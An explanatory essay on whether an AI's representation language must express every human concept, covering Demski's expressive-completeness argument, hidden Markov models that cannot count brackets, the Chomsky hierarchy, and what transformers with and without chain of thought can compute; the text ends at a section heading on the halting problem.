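# How general must an AI's internal representation language be?

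## The argument and the terms it needs

An internal representation language is the system of symbols or states, and the rules for combining them, in which a mind or a program holds its beliefs and hypotheses. A chess program uses one such language to represent positions, and a weather model uses another to represent temperatures and pressures. Many cognitive scientists think that people also have at least one, distinct from English or Dutch. A system that thinks by manipulating representations can consider only what its language can express, so AI researchers have asked how much a program's language must express for the program to match human thought in general. One answer is that the language must cover every concept a human can acquire, since any missing concept would leave the program below human level on the matters that need it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, published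 a version of this argument in 1959, and the AI researcher Abram Demski set out its core in 2012.

### A language with three primitives

Imagine a program that looks at cards one at a time, each showing a single coloured shape, and has to work out which cards count as a "dax". Its language has three primitives, SMALL, RED and CIRCLE, and the connectives AND, OR and NOT. Primitives are representations that the program does not build out of other representations. Psychologists have given people tasks like this since the 1950s. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) uses the same set-up to explain what learning a concept might consist in. In its example, a dax is anything that is SMALL OR RED.

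The program can build SMALL AND RED, NOT CIRCLE, or RED AND NOT (SMALL OR CIRCLE). It can also build "red or a circle, but not both" with a longer expression, (RED OR CIRCLE) AND NOT (RED AND CIRCLE). The compositional closure of a set of primitives is everything that the rules of combination can build from them. Here the closure contains infinitely many expressions, because one can always add another NOT, but only finitely many concepts. A card is either small or not, red or not, and a circle or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of card. A concept includes or excludes each of the eight kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts, and the three connectives can express all of them.

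"The same colour as the last one" is not one of the 256 concepts. Every expression in the language classifies a card only by that card's own size, colour and shape. But this concept applies to a red card that follows another red card and not to an identical red card that follows a green one. Since the two cards have the same size, colour and shape, any expression that is true of one is true of the other, however long the expression is. A concept that a language cannot express at any length is a representational gap in that language.

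Lacking a concept is importantly different from lacking a short way to express it. A language's expressive power is the range of concepts it can express in principle, however long or hard to process the expressions are. Adding a fourth connective meaning "one or the other but not both" would shorten the expression for "red or a circle, though not both" without increasing expressive power. Adding a fourth primitive, BLUE, would increase it, because the original language groups blue cards with green and yellow ones under NOT RED. The number of distinguishable kinds would rise from 8 to 12, and the number of concepts from 256 to 4,096.

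Real systems use richer primitives. Rule and Piantadosi describe a model of early word learning whose primitives take arguments, so that "x lifts y" is written as CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP)). A representation language also doesn't have to contain anything like words. In a neural network, the architecture fixes a space of possible settings for the weights (the numerical strengths of the network's connections), and each setting amounts to a different theory of how to get from inputs to outputs. Training selects among these settings without enlarging the space, and we can ask what lies outside that space, as we did with the 256 concepts.

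### The hypothesis that thought has a language

Philosophers have long asked whether human thinking uses anything like the card program's language. William of Ockham wrote a systematic treatment of mental language around 1323. The modern debate dates from 1975, when the American philosopher Jerry Fodor published *The Language of Thought*. The language of thought hypothesis is the view that thinking operates on mental representations structured like sentences, whose meaning depends on their parts and how those parts are arranged. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains, someone who believes that whales are mammals has a certain psychological relation to a mental sentence, in which one part denotes whales and another denotes mammals. To infer is to move from some of these sentences to others.

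In 1975, Fodor argued that the best theories of perception, decision-making and speech understanding then available all explained their subjects by computation over language-like representations, and concluded that there was good reason to think such representations exist. Two other arguments became better known. The first is based on the *productivity* of thought. A person who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on with no obvious limit except lifespan and patience. A finite brain can manage this if it has a finite stock of primitives and rules that can be applied repeatedly to their own results. The second is based on *systematicity*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if both thoughts contain the same parts in a different order, but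 it would be a strange coincidence if each thought were an unstructured whole.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned these arguments against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They held that the representations in the networks of the time had no constituent structure, so the networks could not account for productivity or systematicity. They also admitted that the appeal to productivity has a weakness, because people only ever think finitely many thoughts, and no argument from first principles shows that this limit reflects a shortage of memory rather than the capacity itself. Systematicity is stronger evidence because it does not require assuming an unlimited capacity, although it is harder to establish in animals and infants, who cannot report their thoughts. Porot and Mandelbaum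 (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, report that present-day defenders treat the view as a working hypothesis that still has serious competitors. Many of them, like Fodor, allow that minds also use images and maps, and some now think that one person may have several languages of thought.

The question of how general an AI's language must be arises even if Fodor is wrong, because maps and images are representations too, and they also have gaps in what they can express. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, the negation of a map is not a map. A picture of an empty park can represent "there is no rabbit in the park", but a thinker with only pictures would struggle to represent "either there is no rabbit or the concert is off". A language can also be productive without being complete. For example, repeated use of "the daughter of" gives infinitely many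 thoughts about John's descendants but none about his wages.

### Languages that can express any computation

Some languages do reach a kind of maximum in what they can compute. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols along a strip of memory. He showed that a single machine of this type can imitate every other one, if it gets a description of the other machine as part of its input. A system is *Turing-universal* if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Some universal machines have fewer than two dozen rules, and the mainstream programming languages are universal too. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which almost everyone in the field accepts, no step-by-step mechanical procedure can calculate anything that these machines cannot. Adding a new primitive to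 a universal language may therefore save a great deal of effort, but it makes no new computation possible.

Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal systems. Turing modelled his machine on a person working with pencil and paper. Many people also learn universal systems, such as programming languages, and reason correctly about how they behave, which Rule and Piantadosi think a non-universal mind could not do. They also argue that if the mind is a computation, then concepts, as parts of the mind, are computations too, and every universal system can express all of them.

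If that is right, a 1980s home computer with unlimited extra memory would already have a sufficiently general language. The step from concepts to computations is open to doubt, because mathematicians have precisely defined some quantities and proved that no program can calculate them in all cases, and it takes some argument to show that grasping such a definition is just another computation. But the answer is unsatisfying even if we grant the step. The home computer has no concept of a mortgage, so having a concept must require more than the possibility of writing a program for it.

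### Demski's argument

For some years before 2012 Demski had argued, on his blogs and on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning a program with the full breadth of human intellect), that AGI would have to wait for the solution of several problems in the foundations of mathematics. His blog post *Truth and AI* (2012) gives the reasoning, which comes to two premises and a conclusion:

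1. A general AI should be able, with enough processing power and training, to learn any concept that humans can learn.
2. To learn a concept, a system must be able to represent it.
3. Therefore, if the system's internal representation cannot handle some such concept even in principle, its designers should extend the representation.

Demski called this requirement *expressive completeness*. He worried about it because a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski seemed to guarantee that every sufficiently powerful language lacks at least one concept. He had set the worry aside by 2010, but when he wrote the post he had begun to doubt his reasons for doing so.

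The first premise specifies what would count as a general AI, so someone who only wants a program that drives lorries or folds proteins can ignore it. Its proviso about processing power and training sets aside how much of either the system would need, which leaves only the question of what it could do in principle.

The second premise is probably a truism for concepts that a system has to reason with, but it is less obvious for concepts that show up only in behaviour. In a review of Fodor's book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett repeated a chess-program designer's remark about a rival's program: "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful, since an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet none of the program's explicit representations was equivalent to "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from the rest of its workings.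 Fodor replied that a system needs to represent only the rules it consults, not every rule it conforms to. That is a fair defence of the language of thought, but it leaves a gap in the second premise, because training might give a program every habit that goes with a concept without giving its language an expression for the concept. Such a program might perform perfectly well, even though it could not draw conclusions from the concept, explain it or apply it to a new problem by reasoning.

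Demski's conclusion is advice to designers. To get from there to a forecast about what an AI will be able to do, one has to add a further step:

4. If an AI's language has a gap where humans have a concept, the AI will stay below human level on every task that needs that concept.

The cards show what this assumes. Suppose that a dax is any card of the same colour as the last one, and that someone draws cards at random from a deck with equal numbers of red and green, putting each card back. The card program will be right half the time, even after studying a million cards, because the present card carries no information about the previous one. Its performance ceiling is 50 per cent, while a child who remembers one card can be right every time. Now suppose instead that nine cards in ten are red. The program can adopt the rule "a dax is anything RED" and be right 90 per cent of the time, since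 a red card usually follows a red card and a green card seldom follows a green one. The same gap in the language lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points in the first deck and 10 in the second. In some decks, a gap doesn't lower accuracy at all. If every card is either red or blue, a program without BLUE can use NOT RED and never make a mistake.

The step from gap to ceiling thus assumes that no substitute built from the available concepts does nearly as well, which depends on the task at least as much as on the language. It also assumes that the language stays fixed. A programmer could remove the ceiling in the red and green deck by adding the primitive LAST-WAS-RED, which allows the expression (RED AND LAST-WAS-RED) OR (NOT RED AND NOT LAST-WAS-RED). If the program could invent that primitive itself, or keep notes outside its own language, the gap would be temporary. Finally, the step assumes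 that people use the concept when they do the task well, which is easy to check for cards but much harder to check for most of what people are good at.

### What a program could be told

More than fifty years before Demski's post, John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) made the similar point that a program can learn only what it is capable of being told. This principle lay behind McCarthy's proposed program, the "advice taker", which would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, draw immediate conclusions from them and act on some of those conclusions. A user could improve its behaviour by making statements to it, with hardly more knowledge of its inner workings than one needs to instruct another person.

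McCarthy's example was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which improved with practice by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position. The programmer had chosen those features in advance. McCarthy saw no way for the program, or for any other scheme then available, to discover a strategic principle as abstract as the one that players call the opposition. He thought that to discover an abstraction, a machine would most likely have to be able to represent it "in some relatively simple way".

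The qualification about simplicity separates McCarthy from Demski. McCarthy listed five features that a system would need to evolve human-level intelligence. The first was that it should be able to represent all behaviours. He considered this problem solved, because Turing machines, networks of artificial neurons and ordinary computer programs could each do it. The second was that interesting changes in behaviour should have simple expressions, and none of the three met this requirement. Interesting programs are extremely rare among all possible programs, and a small change in strategy that a player could describe in one sentence might require changes throughout the code. He compared this to a species whose genes were blueprints, where a mutation would usually produce a wart or parts that didn't meet. He wrote that most of his work went into the second requirement.

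McCarthy's principle about telling looks too strong as he worded it. A neural network can learn to recognise a face even though nobody could have told it in sentences how to set its weights. But McCarthy saw that a language can be general enough to express every idea and still be nearly useless for finding any of them.

### Four senses of "can express"

Demski's second premise requires that a system be able to represent a concept. People discussing this use "represent" and "express" for at least four different abilities, each more demanding than the last.

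A concept is *definable* in a language if some expression of the language, however long, picks it out. For example, "red or a circle, though not both" is definable in the card language, but "the same colour as the last one" is not. Every computation is definable in a Turing-universal language.

A concept is *admissible* for a learner if it figures in a hypothesis to which the learner gives a probability greater than zero. The term makes most sense for Bayesian learners, which start with a set of possible models of the world (the hypothesis space), give each model a starting weight (its prior probability), and revise the weights as observations come in. The rule for revising them is

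P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

where h is a hypothesis and d the data. If P(h) is zero at the start, the right-hand side is zero whatever the data are. No amount of evidence can promote a hypothesis that was not in the running to begin with, and Rule and Piantadosi note that this holds for any procedure that only redistributes belief over options laid down beforehand. A version of the card program that considered only rules of the form "this AND that" could define SMALL OR RED in its language and would never come to believe it.

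Demski's post has a more striking example, which goes back to Descartes's evil demon. Suppose that a learner predicts a series of events, each with two possible outcomes, and that a demon repeats the learner's calculations and always brings about the outcome the learner considers less likely. The demon is easy to describe. If the learner is a program, the demon is a program too, and any Turing-universal language can define it. Yet the learner cannot have given the demon hypothesis any prior weight. Because the demon always picks the less likely outcome, the learner gives each event that actually happens a probability of at most 1/2, and gives the first n events together a probability of at most (1/2)ⁿ. If the demon hypothesis had a positive prior weight w, the learner would have to give those same events a probability of at least w, since the demon hypothesis predicts them with certainty.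 This is impossible once n is large enough that (1/2)ⁿ is less than w. Every learner of this type therefore leaves out at least one hypothesis that is definable and, intuitively, quite simple. Demski points out that the learner's beliefs drift towards whichever admissible models fit the observations least badly, and a learner facing the demon will end up treating the world as random, which is the best it can do in that situation.

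A concept is *learnable* if the learner can reach it from an amount of data that it could realistically get. Suppose the right hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a million. If each observation doubles its odds, twenty observations will bring it to about even odds. If each observation improves the odds by only one per cent, it will need about 1,400, and a learner that sees three examples in its lifetime will never get there. The learner must also come across the hypothesis in the first place. Many practical programs draw candidates at random from their hypothesis space instead of searching all of it, so they may never try a hypothesis that has a respectable probability. McCarthy's complaint that interesting programs are rare was about learnability.

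Finally, a concept is *usable* if the system can think with it using the resources it has. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine no more than five symbols at once. It can't directly express a concept that takes six primitives. But if it defines one new symbol for three of the primitives and another for the other three, it can express the same concept with two symbols. Rule and Piantadosi count this as a real gain in what such a mind can express, and in practice it is one. In the terms used here, the concept was definable from the beginning, and the new symbols made it usable. A concept can also be easy to state but too hard to apply. "The prime factors of this thousand-digit number" is clear, but for some such numbers no known method can find the factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

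The argument for expressive completeness changes with each meaning of "represent" on this list. If "represent" means "define", the second premise is hard to deny, at least for concepts that a system reasons with, and a gap is serious because neither data nor computing power will fill it. The requirement is also very easy to meet, provided that human concepts are computations, since any Turing-universal language meets it. The argument therefore rules out the card program and similarly restricted designs, but does not count against a system that can write and run its own programs. If "represent" means "admit as a hypothesis", the second premise is still true of Bayesian learners, but even a learner with a universal language can fail to meet the requirement, and the demon shows that no learner can admit everything.

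If the premise is about learnability, it is nearly a tautology, that a system can learn only what it is able to learn. The first premise then has to supply all the substance. It would have to claim that a general AI can learn human concepts from roughly as much data as people need, or at least from as much as its makers can supply, and only experiments can show whether that is true. If the premise is about usability, it is false, because a student or a program can learn what a prime factor is without being able to factorise large numbers.

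An argument can go wrong by starting with one sense and ending with another. A program may do badly at a task even though its language can define the relevant concept, because the concept is inadmissible, or is admissible but too hard to learn or use. Likewise, a proof that a language is universal does not show that a program using it will ever acquire a given concept. New primitives fix a gap in what the language can define, and a different prior fixes inadmissibility. Better data, more memory or an abbreviation may make a concept easier to learn or use. Demski's phrases "even in principle" and "enough processing power and training" fit definability best, but a failure in any of the four senses can cause the performance ceiling that makes the argument interesting.

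### As general as human thought

The first premise requires only that the AI can learn any concept that *humans* can learn, whereas "completeness" suggests a language with no gaps at all. For example, no Bayesian learner can give the demon hypothesis any weight, so every such learner falls short of maximal generality. But a demon that could calculate a person's expectations would fool that person too. A gap that people share with the machine cannot keep the machine below human level.

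Maximal generality may not be desirable, because a more expressive language tends to be harder to reason with. One version of the Web Ontology Language, a formal language for describing categories of things to computers, deliberately leaves out negation so that programs can draw conclusions in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. If a designer added every construct that might be useful, the machine could represent almost anything but would be able to answer very few questions about it.

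The human standard has other difficulties, whether or not human language can express everything. Human concepts change. Nobody in 1800 had the concept of a Turing machine, and since the premise covers what humans can learn, it must include concepts that no one has thought of yet. Two languages can also each express something that the other cannot, in which case neither is more general. The card program has SMALL, RED and CIRCLE. Another program with SMALL, RED and LAST-WAS-RED could track colours from one card to the next but could not tell a circle from a square. An AI might likewise have concepts that people lack while missing some of theirs. It would fail Demski's requirement, but it could still do better than people at any task for which its concepts worked as well as theirs.

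## A finite-state learner that cannot learn to count

Demski used hidden Markov models, a standard tool for finding patterns in sequences, as one example of a real system that lacks a concept. In *Truth and AI* he wrote that an AI based on them cannot learn nested parentheses and "will never learn to count". This is the clearest case of a missing concept that lowers performance, since one can prove that the concept is missing and calculate how much this lowers performance.

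A hidden Markov model treats a sequence of symbols as the output of an unseen process that is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step the process emits a symbol and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A learner adjusts these probabilities to make the observed sequences as likely as possible, but the designer usually chooses the number of states. The current state is the only information the model keeps about the past, so two histories that end in the same state have exactly the same possible futures.

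### Nine depths and eight states

In a balanced string of brackets, such as (()()), every opening bracket is paired with a later closing bracket. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. A program that tracks the depth can determine whether another closing bracket may come next and whether the string may end.

No hidden Markov model with k states can generate all of these strings and no others. A model that generates them all must be able to produce d opening brackets followed by d closing ones, for every d from 0 to k. In each case, it is in some state just after the last opening bracket (for d = 0, this is its starting state). There are k + 1 depths and only k states, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two depths, i and a larger one j, must share a state. From the shared state the model can emit j closing brackets and stop, since it does so after j opening ones.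 It can therefore do the same after only i opening ones, because its current state is its only record of the past. The resulting string has too many closing brackets, yet the model gives it a probability above zero.

With eight states, at least two of the nine depths from 0 to 8 must share a state. If depths 3 and 8 share one, the model can produce three opening brackets followed by eight closing ones. It can also open eight brackets, close three and then stop. Different probabilities would only move the mistake to another pair of depths. A program that predicts with the model keeps a probability for each of the eight states, and these probabilities can hold some information about the depth, but the model still gives the faulty strings a nonzero probability.

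Such a learner can at best fit the shallow cases. It can use one state for each depth from 0 to 7 and make no mistakes on strings that stay within that range. Suppose that every string reaches depth 1, half reach depth 2, a quarter reach depth 3 and so on. Then only one string in 128 reaches depth 8, and the learner handles the other 99.2 per cent. If a string's greatest depth is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, the same learner handles 7 per cent. More training data will not help in either case.

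More states would help, but each one adds only one level of depth, and the learner has to learn how to behave at each level separately. A counter that stores the depth as a ten-digit binary number can distinguish 1,024 depths with one rule for adding and one for subtracting, whereas the hidden Markov model needs 1,024 states and enough data to fit each.

The pigeonhole argument also applies to people and laptops, because their memory is finite. Most people lose track of a spoken sentence well before the eighth nested clause. But someone who can count has a rule that does not depend on any particular depth, and can use pencil and paper to extend the memory that the rule works on. In the hidden Markov model, the rule and the memory are the same table, so the memory cannot be extended without changing the rule.

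### Where counting sits among grammars

In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into four nested levels. Each level corresponds to a type of machine, and the machines differ in their memory. The table follows *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022).

| Level | Memory of the matching machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | The current state only | Some 0s followed by some 1s |
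| Context-free | A state and an unlimited stack | Strings that read the same backwards |
| Context-sensitive | A state and a tape of bounded length | Any string written twice in a row |
| Recursively enumerable | A state and an unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that eventually stop |

The strings that a hidden Markov model can generate always form a regular language, while nested brackets form a context-free language that is not regular. A machine can process nested brackets with a stack, which is a pile of symbols where only the top one is accessible. *Pushing* puts a symbol on the pile and *popping* takes the top one off. With one type of bracket, the stack serves only as a counter, but with several types it must also keep track of their types and order, because ([]) is correct and ([)] is not.

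English subject-verb agreement needs nothing stronger than a context-free grammar, one level above finite-state grammars, although Demski also wrote in his post that an AI based on context-free grammars will never learn the general rule. One rule can build a sentence from a singular noun phrase and a singular verb phrase, and a second can do the same for the plural. The number of words between subject and verb doesn't matter, because those words are part of the noun phrase and each rule matches the whole noun phrase with the verb phrase. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) suggests testing language models on openings such as "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised" by comparing the probabilities of "was" and "were". The two-rule grammar produces the correct verb at any depth of nesting.

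That grammar lacks a single statement of the rule. It has one version for the singular and one for the plural, and a language that also distinguished three persons would need six. Demski may have meant such a single statement by the "general" rule. If so, he was complaining, like McCarthy, that the idea has no simple expression, not that the language cannot express it.

Swiss German is a sounder example. Shieber (1985), in *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*, used clauses that mean "we let the children help Hans paint the house", with the word order "we the children Hans the house let help paint". The nouns come first and their verbs follow in the same order. The verb for "let" requires an accusative object and the verb for "help" requires a dative one. The article marks the case, so Hans is "de Hans" as the object of "let" and "em Hans" as the object of "help", and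 each article has to match a verb several words later. A stack returns the most recently stored item first, so it would return "Hans" before "the children", but the first verb, "let", takes "the children" as its object.

Shieber's proof considers clauses with m accusative nouns, then n dative nouns, then m verbs like "let" and n verbs like "help". No context-free grammar can generate exactly the strings with these matching counts. Mathematicians had already shown that the strings in a context-free language that fit a finite-state pattern also form a context-free language, so Swiss German as a whole cannot be context-free. Dutch word order crosses in the same way, but Dutch has no case marking that has to match the verbs. *Parsing Beyond CFG* (Kallmeyer and Bladier, 2018) explains that the Dutch strings amount roughly to k nouns followed by k verbs, which a context-free grammar can handle.

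Shieber's evidence came from four speakers of the Zürich dialect, who judged 62 clauses and agreed on the vast majority. He admitted that this was not a controlled experiment, and that judgments get weaker much beyond triple embedding. An opponent could say that real clauses never go deeper than five levels, or a hundred, and that the capped language would be context-free. Shieber replied that the same reasoning would make every human language finite. That is a good reply for a linguist who wants to describe what speakers know, but it is less persuasive for someone building a machine, since a context-free learner with a cap of five would go wrong only on clauses that speakers themselves are unsure about. People do have a rule here that the learner's language cannot express, but lacking it would cause the learner to make almost no errors.

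The Chomsky hierarchy is a poor guide to which grammars people find hard to learn. *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019) cites experiments in which participants learned artificial grammars equally well regardless of the grammars' level in the hierarchy. The hierarchy classifies grammars by the memory needed to process them, and a designer would have to add memory to a finite-state learner for it to count.

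### Would the learner use a stack if it had one?

The obvious fix is to give the hidden Markov learner memory. Demski's post describes an agent that fits a hidden Markov model to its experience and then uses the model to choose the actions it predicts will bring the most reward. The designer adds an empty stack and two actions, push and pop. When the agent pops a symbol, it observes that symbol. A finite-state controller with a stack is suited to matching nested brackets, so the enlarged system could in principle solve the task by pushing at every opening bracket and popping at every closing one. Demski asked whether it would learn to do so.

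Demski thought the agent would not learn to use the stack. Pushing a symbol brings no immediate reward. The reward comes only when the agent pops the symbol again, perhaps many steps later. To choose the push, the planner must predict that reward, which requires the model to keep track of what is on the stack in the meantime. A hidden Markov model cannot do this for a stack of unlimited size, so the agent's model represents pushing as pointless and the symbols that come off the stack as largely unpredictable. The agent therefore leaves the stack alone and never gathers the experience that might have changed its model. Demski took this as evidence against his own 2010 hope that AI systems would see the advantages of a richer language and adopt it by themselves.

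The argument needs a small qualification for short delays. An eight-state model can represent a stack with one or two symbols on it, so the agent could foresee the benefit of pushing a symbol that it will need two steps later. But this helps the agent little, because its own states can hold the same information over such short delays.

The conclusion depends much more on the agent planning. An agent could instead try actions at random and repeat whatever it was doing before a reward came. On the string (()), it would choose whether to push, pop or do nothing at each of the four brackets. If it is rewarded only when all four choices are right, it will succeed by luck about once in 81 attempts, which is often enough for the habit to grow. The habit is the same at every depth, so what the agent learns on shallow strings also works on deep ones. It never has to predict why pushing leads to reward.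 It does have to start with short strings, because on a string of twenty brackets it would succeed by luck only about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

Delétang and colleagues tested a third type of learner, the Stack-RNN. It is a stack attached to a recurrent neural network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-size internal state forward. At each step the Stack-RNN performs a weighted mixture of push, pop and doing nothing, rather than choosing one of them. The final error therefore varies smoothly with the weights, and the training procedure can calculate how a little more pushing early on would have reduced it. The procedure works backwards from mistakes that have already occurred, so it needs no forecast.

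The network did learn to use the stack. To reverse a string, it pushed symbols until the input ended and then popped them. In arithmetic with brackets, it pushed its latest result when a bracket opened and popped it when the bracket closed. Demski's answer therefore seems right for his planner but wrong for learners in general. At the end of his post, he advised looking for learning methods for which the answer would be "yes".

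These results come from a study in which Delétang and colleagues tested 20,910 models on 15 tasks. They trained each model on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500, so a model that had only memorised the short cases would fail. They counted a score of 90 per cent or more as success and reported the best of ten training runs. The table gives some of the scores. Guessing would score 50 per cent on most of these tasks, and 20 per cent on bracketed arithmetic and sorting.

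| Task | RNN | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of 1s (regular) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string (context-free) | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Arithmetic with brackets (context-free) | 41.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 59.2 | 32.5 |
| Write a string twice (context-sensitive) | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Sort symbols (context-sensitive) | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

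The plain recurrent network (RNN) reached only the regular level. With a stack it reached the context-free level, and with a tape it went further. The LSTM, a recurrent network whose internal values can act as counters, did best at sorting, which is a counting task. The networks didn't fit these levels perfectly, since even the one with a tape failed at binary multiplication. A low score also doesn't prove that a network can't express a solution, because, as Delétang and colleagues pointed out, suitable weights might exist that their training failed to find.

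### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The transformer scored little better than chance on the odd-or-even task, which a machine with two states can do perfectly. Transformers are the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes all the lists through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. In each layer, every list can take in information from the others at the same time.

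This makes the Chomsky hierarchy an awkward measure, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Theorists instead compare transformers to circuits of fixed depth. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates (a majority gate checks whether more than half of its inputs are 1), using a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

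Such a transformer can count one type of bracket. If each opening bracket scores +1 and each closing bracket −1, one layer can compute the average score so far at every position. The brackets match if the average never drops below zero and is exactly zero at the end, which later layers can check. The hidden Markov learner, however many states it has, fails once the brackets are nested deeply enough.

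Neither system's language is more general than the other's, because the result reverses in a shell game. Five different coins sit under five cups, and a player swaps two cups at a time. There are 120 arrangements, so a machine with 120 states can follow the coins through any number of swaps. A transformer that answers immediately cannot do this for games of every length, unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ turn out to be equal, which most theorists doubt. The finite-state machine takes one step for every swap, while the transformer has to process any number of swaps in the same few layers.

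Transformers can get around the limit by writing. A language model produces one token, adds it to the text, reads the whole text again and produces the next, so it can write down intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before it answers. In the shell game it could write the new arrangement after every swap, which leaves only one swap to work out at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how the gain depends on the number of steps:

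- If the steps grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little, and they found no concrete problem for which so few steps would help.
- If the steps grow in proportion to the length, it can simulate any finite-state machine. Everything it can recognise stays within the context-sensitive languages.
- If the steps can grow as any polynomial in the length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

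The positive results are about idealised transformers with simplified attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them.

A transformer with no limit on its steps can simulate any Turing machine. In the method Kolaitis and Sengupta describe, the text serves as the machine's tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the current position, the transformer adds up all the moves to get the position, looks for the last time the machine was there and reads off the symbol it wrote then. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which gain extra steps by running the same layers repeatedly instead of writing tokens.

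A model that can write to itself has roughly the workspace that Demski imagined, and his question about learning to use it applies here too. In part of the training of current models, developers let a model write out its reasoning and reward it when the final answer is correct. This method doesn't rely on foresight and is close to how the trial-and-error learner above learns. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* that researchers have credited it with recent gains in reasoning, though they still debate how much it contributed. The models also don't start from random actions, since they have already read a great deal of step-by-step working by people.

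### How trained models fail

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides the finite-state level into four grades of difficulty, using analogies from programming. In the easiest, a variable gets a value once and keeps it. In the second it can get a new value, in the third the new value can depend on the old one (x becomes x + 5), and in the fourth variables can exchange values, as in the shell game. On the first three grades, networks with recurrent parts that were trained directly on these tasks could handle much longer sequences than they had seen in training. On the fourth, they could do so only to a limited extent. Transformers trained in the same way failed on longer sequences even in the easiest grade. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two grades, got worse on the other two as the sequences grew longer, and scored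 close to zero on the hardest problems.

The theory does not predict such results reliably. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers learned some languages inside and some outside each class that theorists had proposed for them. Proofs of impossibility can also depend on idealisations. An earlier theorem showed that one family of recurrent networks could not do the odd-or-even task, assuming exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* constructs a network of this kind that does the task, using rounding errors to produce the alternation that is impossible with exact arithmetic.

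How accuracy falls as problems get longer or deeper gives some indication of whether a system lacks a concept or merely makes slips. A learner with one state for each depth up to 7 should be perfect up to depth 7 and then fail. A system that has the right rule but slips at one step in every few hundred should decline smoothly, since its chance of getting through n steps without error shrinks exponentially with n. Laber and colleagues tested five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, which write out their reasoning, on addition, bracket-matching, odd-or-even and look-up problems of up to 500 items. Accuracy followed the second pattern, falling roughly exponentially with the length of the problem.

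For addition, accuracy decayed over a length of about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, roughly as expected if they made one error in every 26 and 364 numbers, respectively. Doubling a model's size multiplied this length by about 1.6. These models were small by 2026 standards, but the pattern suggests that they were unreliably using a procedure they could already express.

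Other studies suggest the same. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models reliably counted how often one word occurred in a text but did considerably worse when counting several words at once. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), models seemed to interpret the rules of a formal language correctly but lost track when applying them to deeply nested strings. That diagnosis deserves some caution because it came from another language model that graded the errors.

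*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested chains of deduction instead of counting. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to 16 steps and declined at 20 to 22, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell sharply between 14 and 16 steps and was near chance at 22. These declines look more sudden than gradual, but a drop at a certain length does not by itself show that a concept is missing.

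A model can also run out of room for written reasoning. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) asked leading models to act as a stack machine for strings with 30 types of bracket nested at most five deep. A finite-state machine would need about 25 million states for this, one for every possible stack, whereas a stack machine needs room for only five symbols. The models' reasoning counted towards their output limit, which restricted how long the test strings could be. The instructions also forbade tools. A model that may write and run a short program can have the program keep track of the stack.

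## A black box that appears to solve the halting problem

The finite-state learner could not count because its designer had restricted it to one narrow type of model. A designer could instead let a learner consider every model that a computer can run. That learner could count, match brackets and handle Swiss German. In a mailing-list post titled *is induction unformalizable?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2005) argued that this learner would still lack a concept that people have. Dai made the argument with a story about aliens who sell a device that no program can imitate.

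### The halting problem and the universal prior

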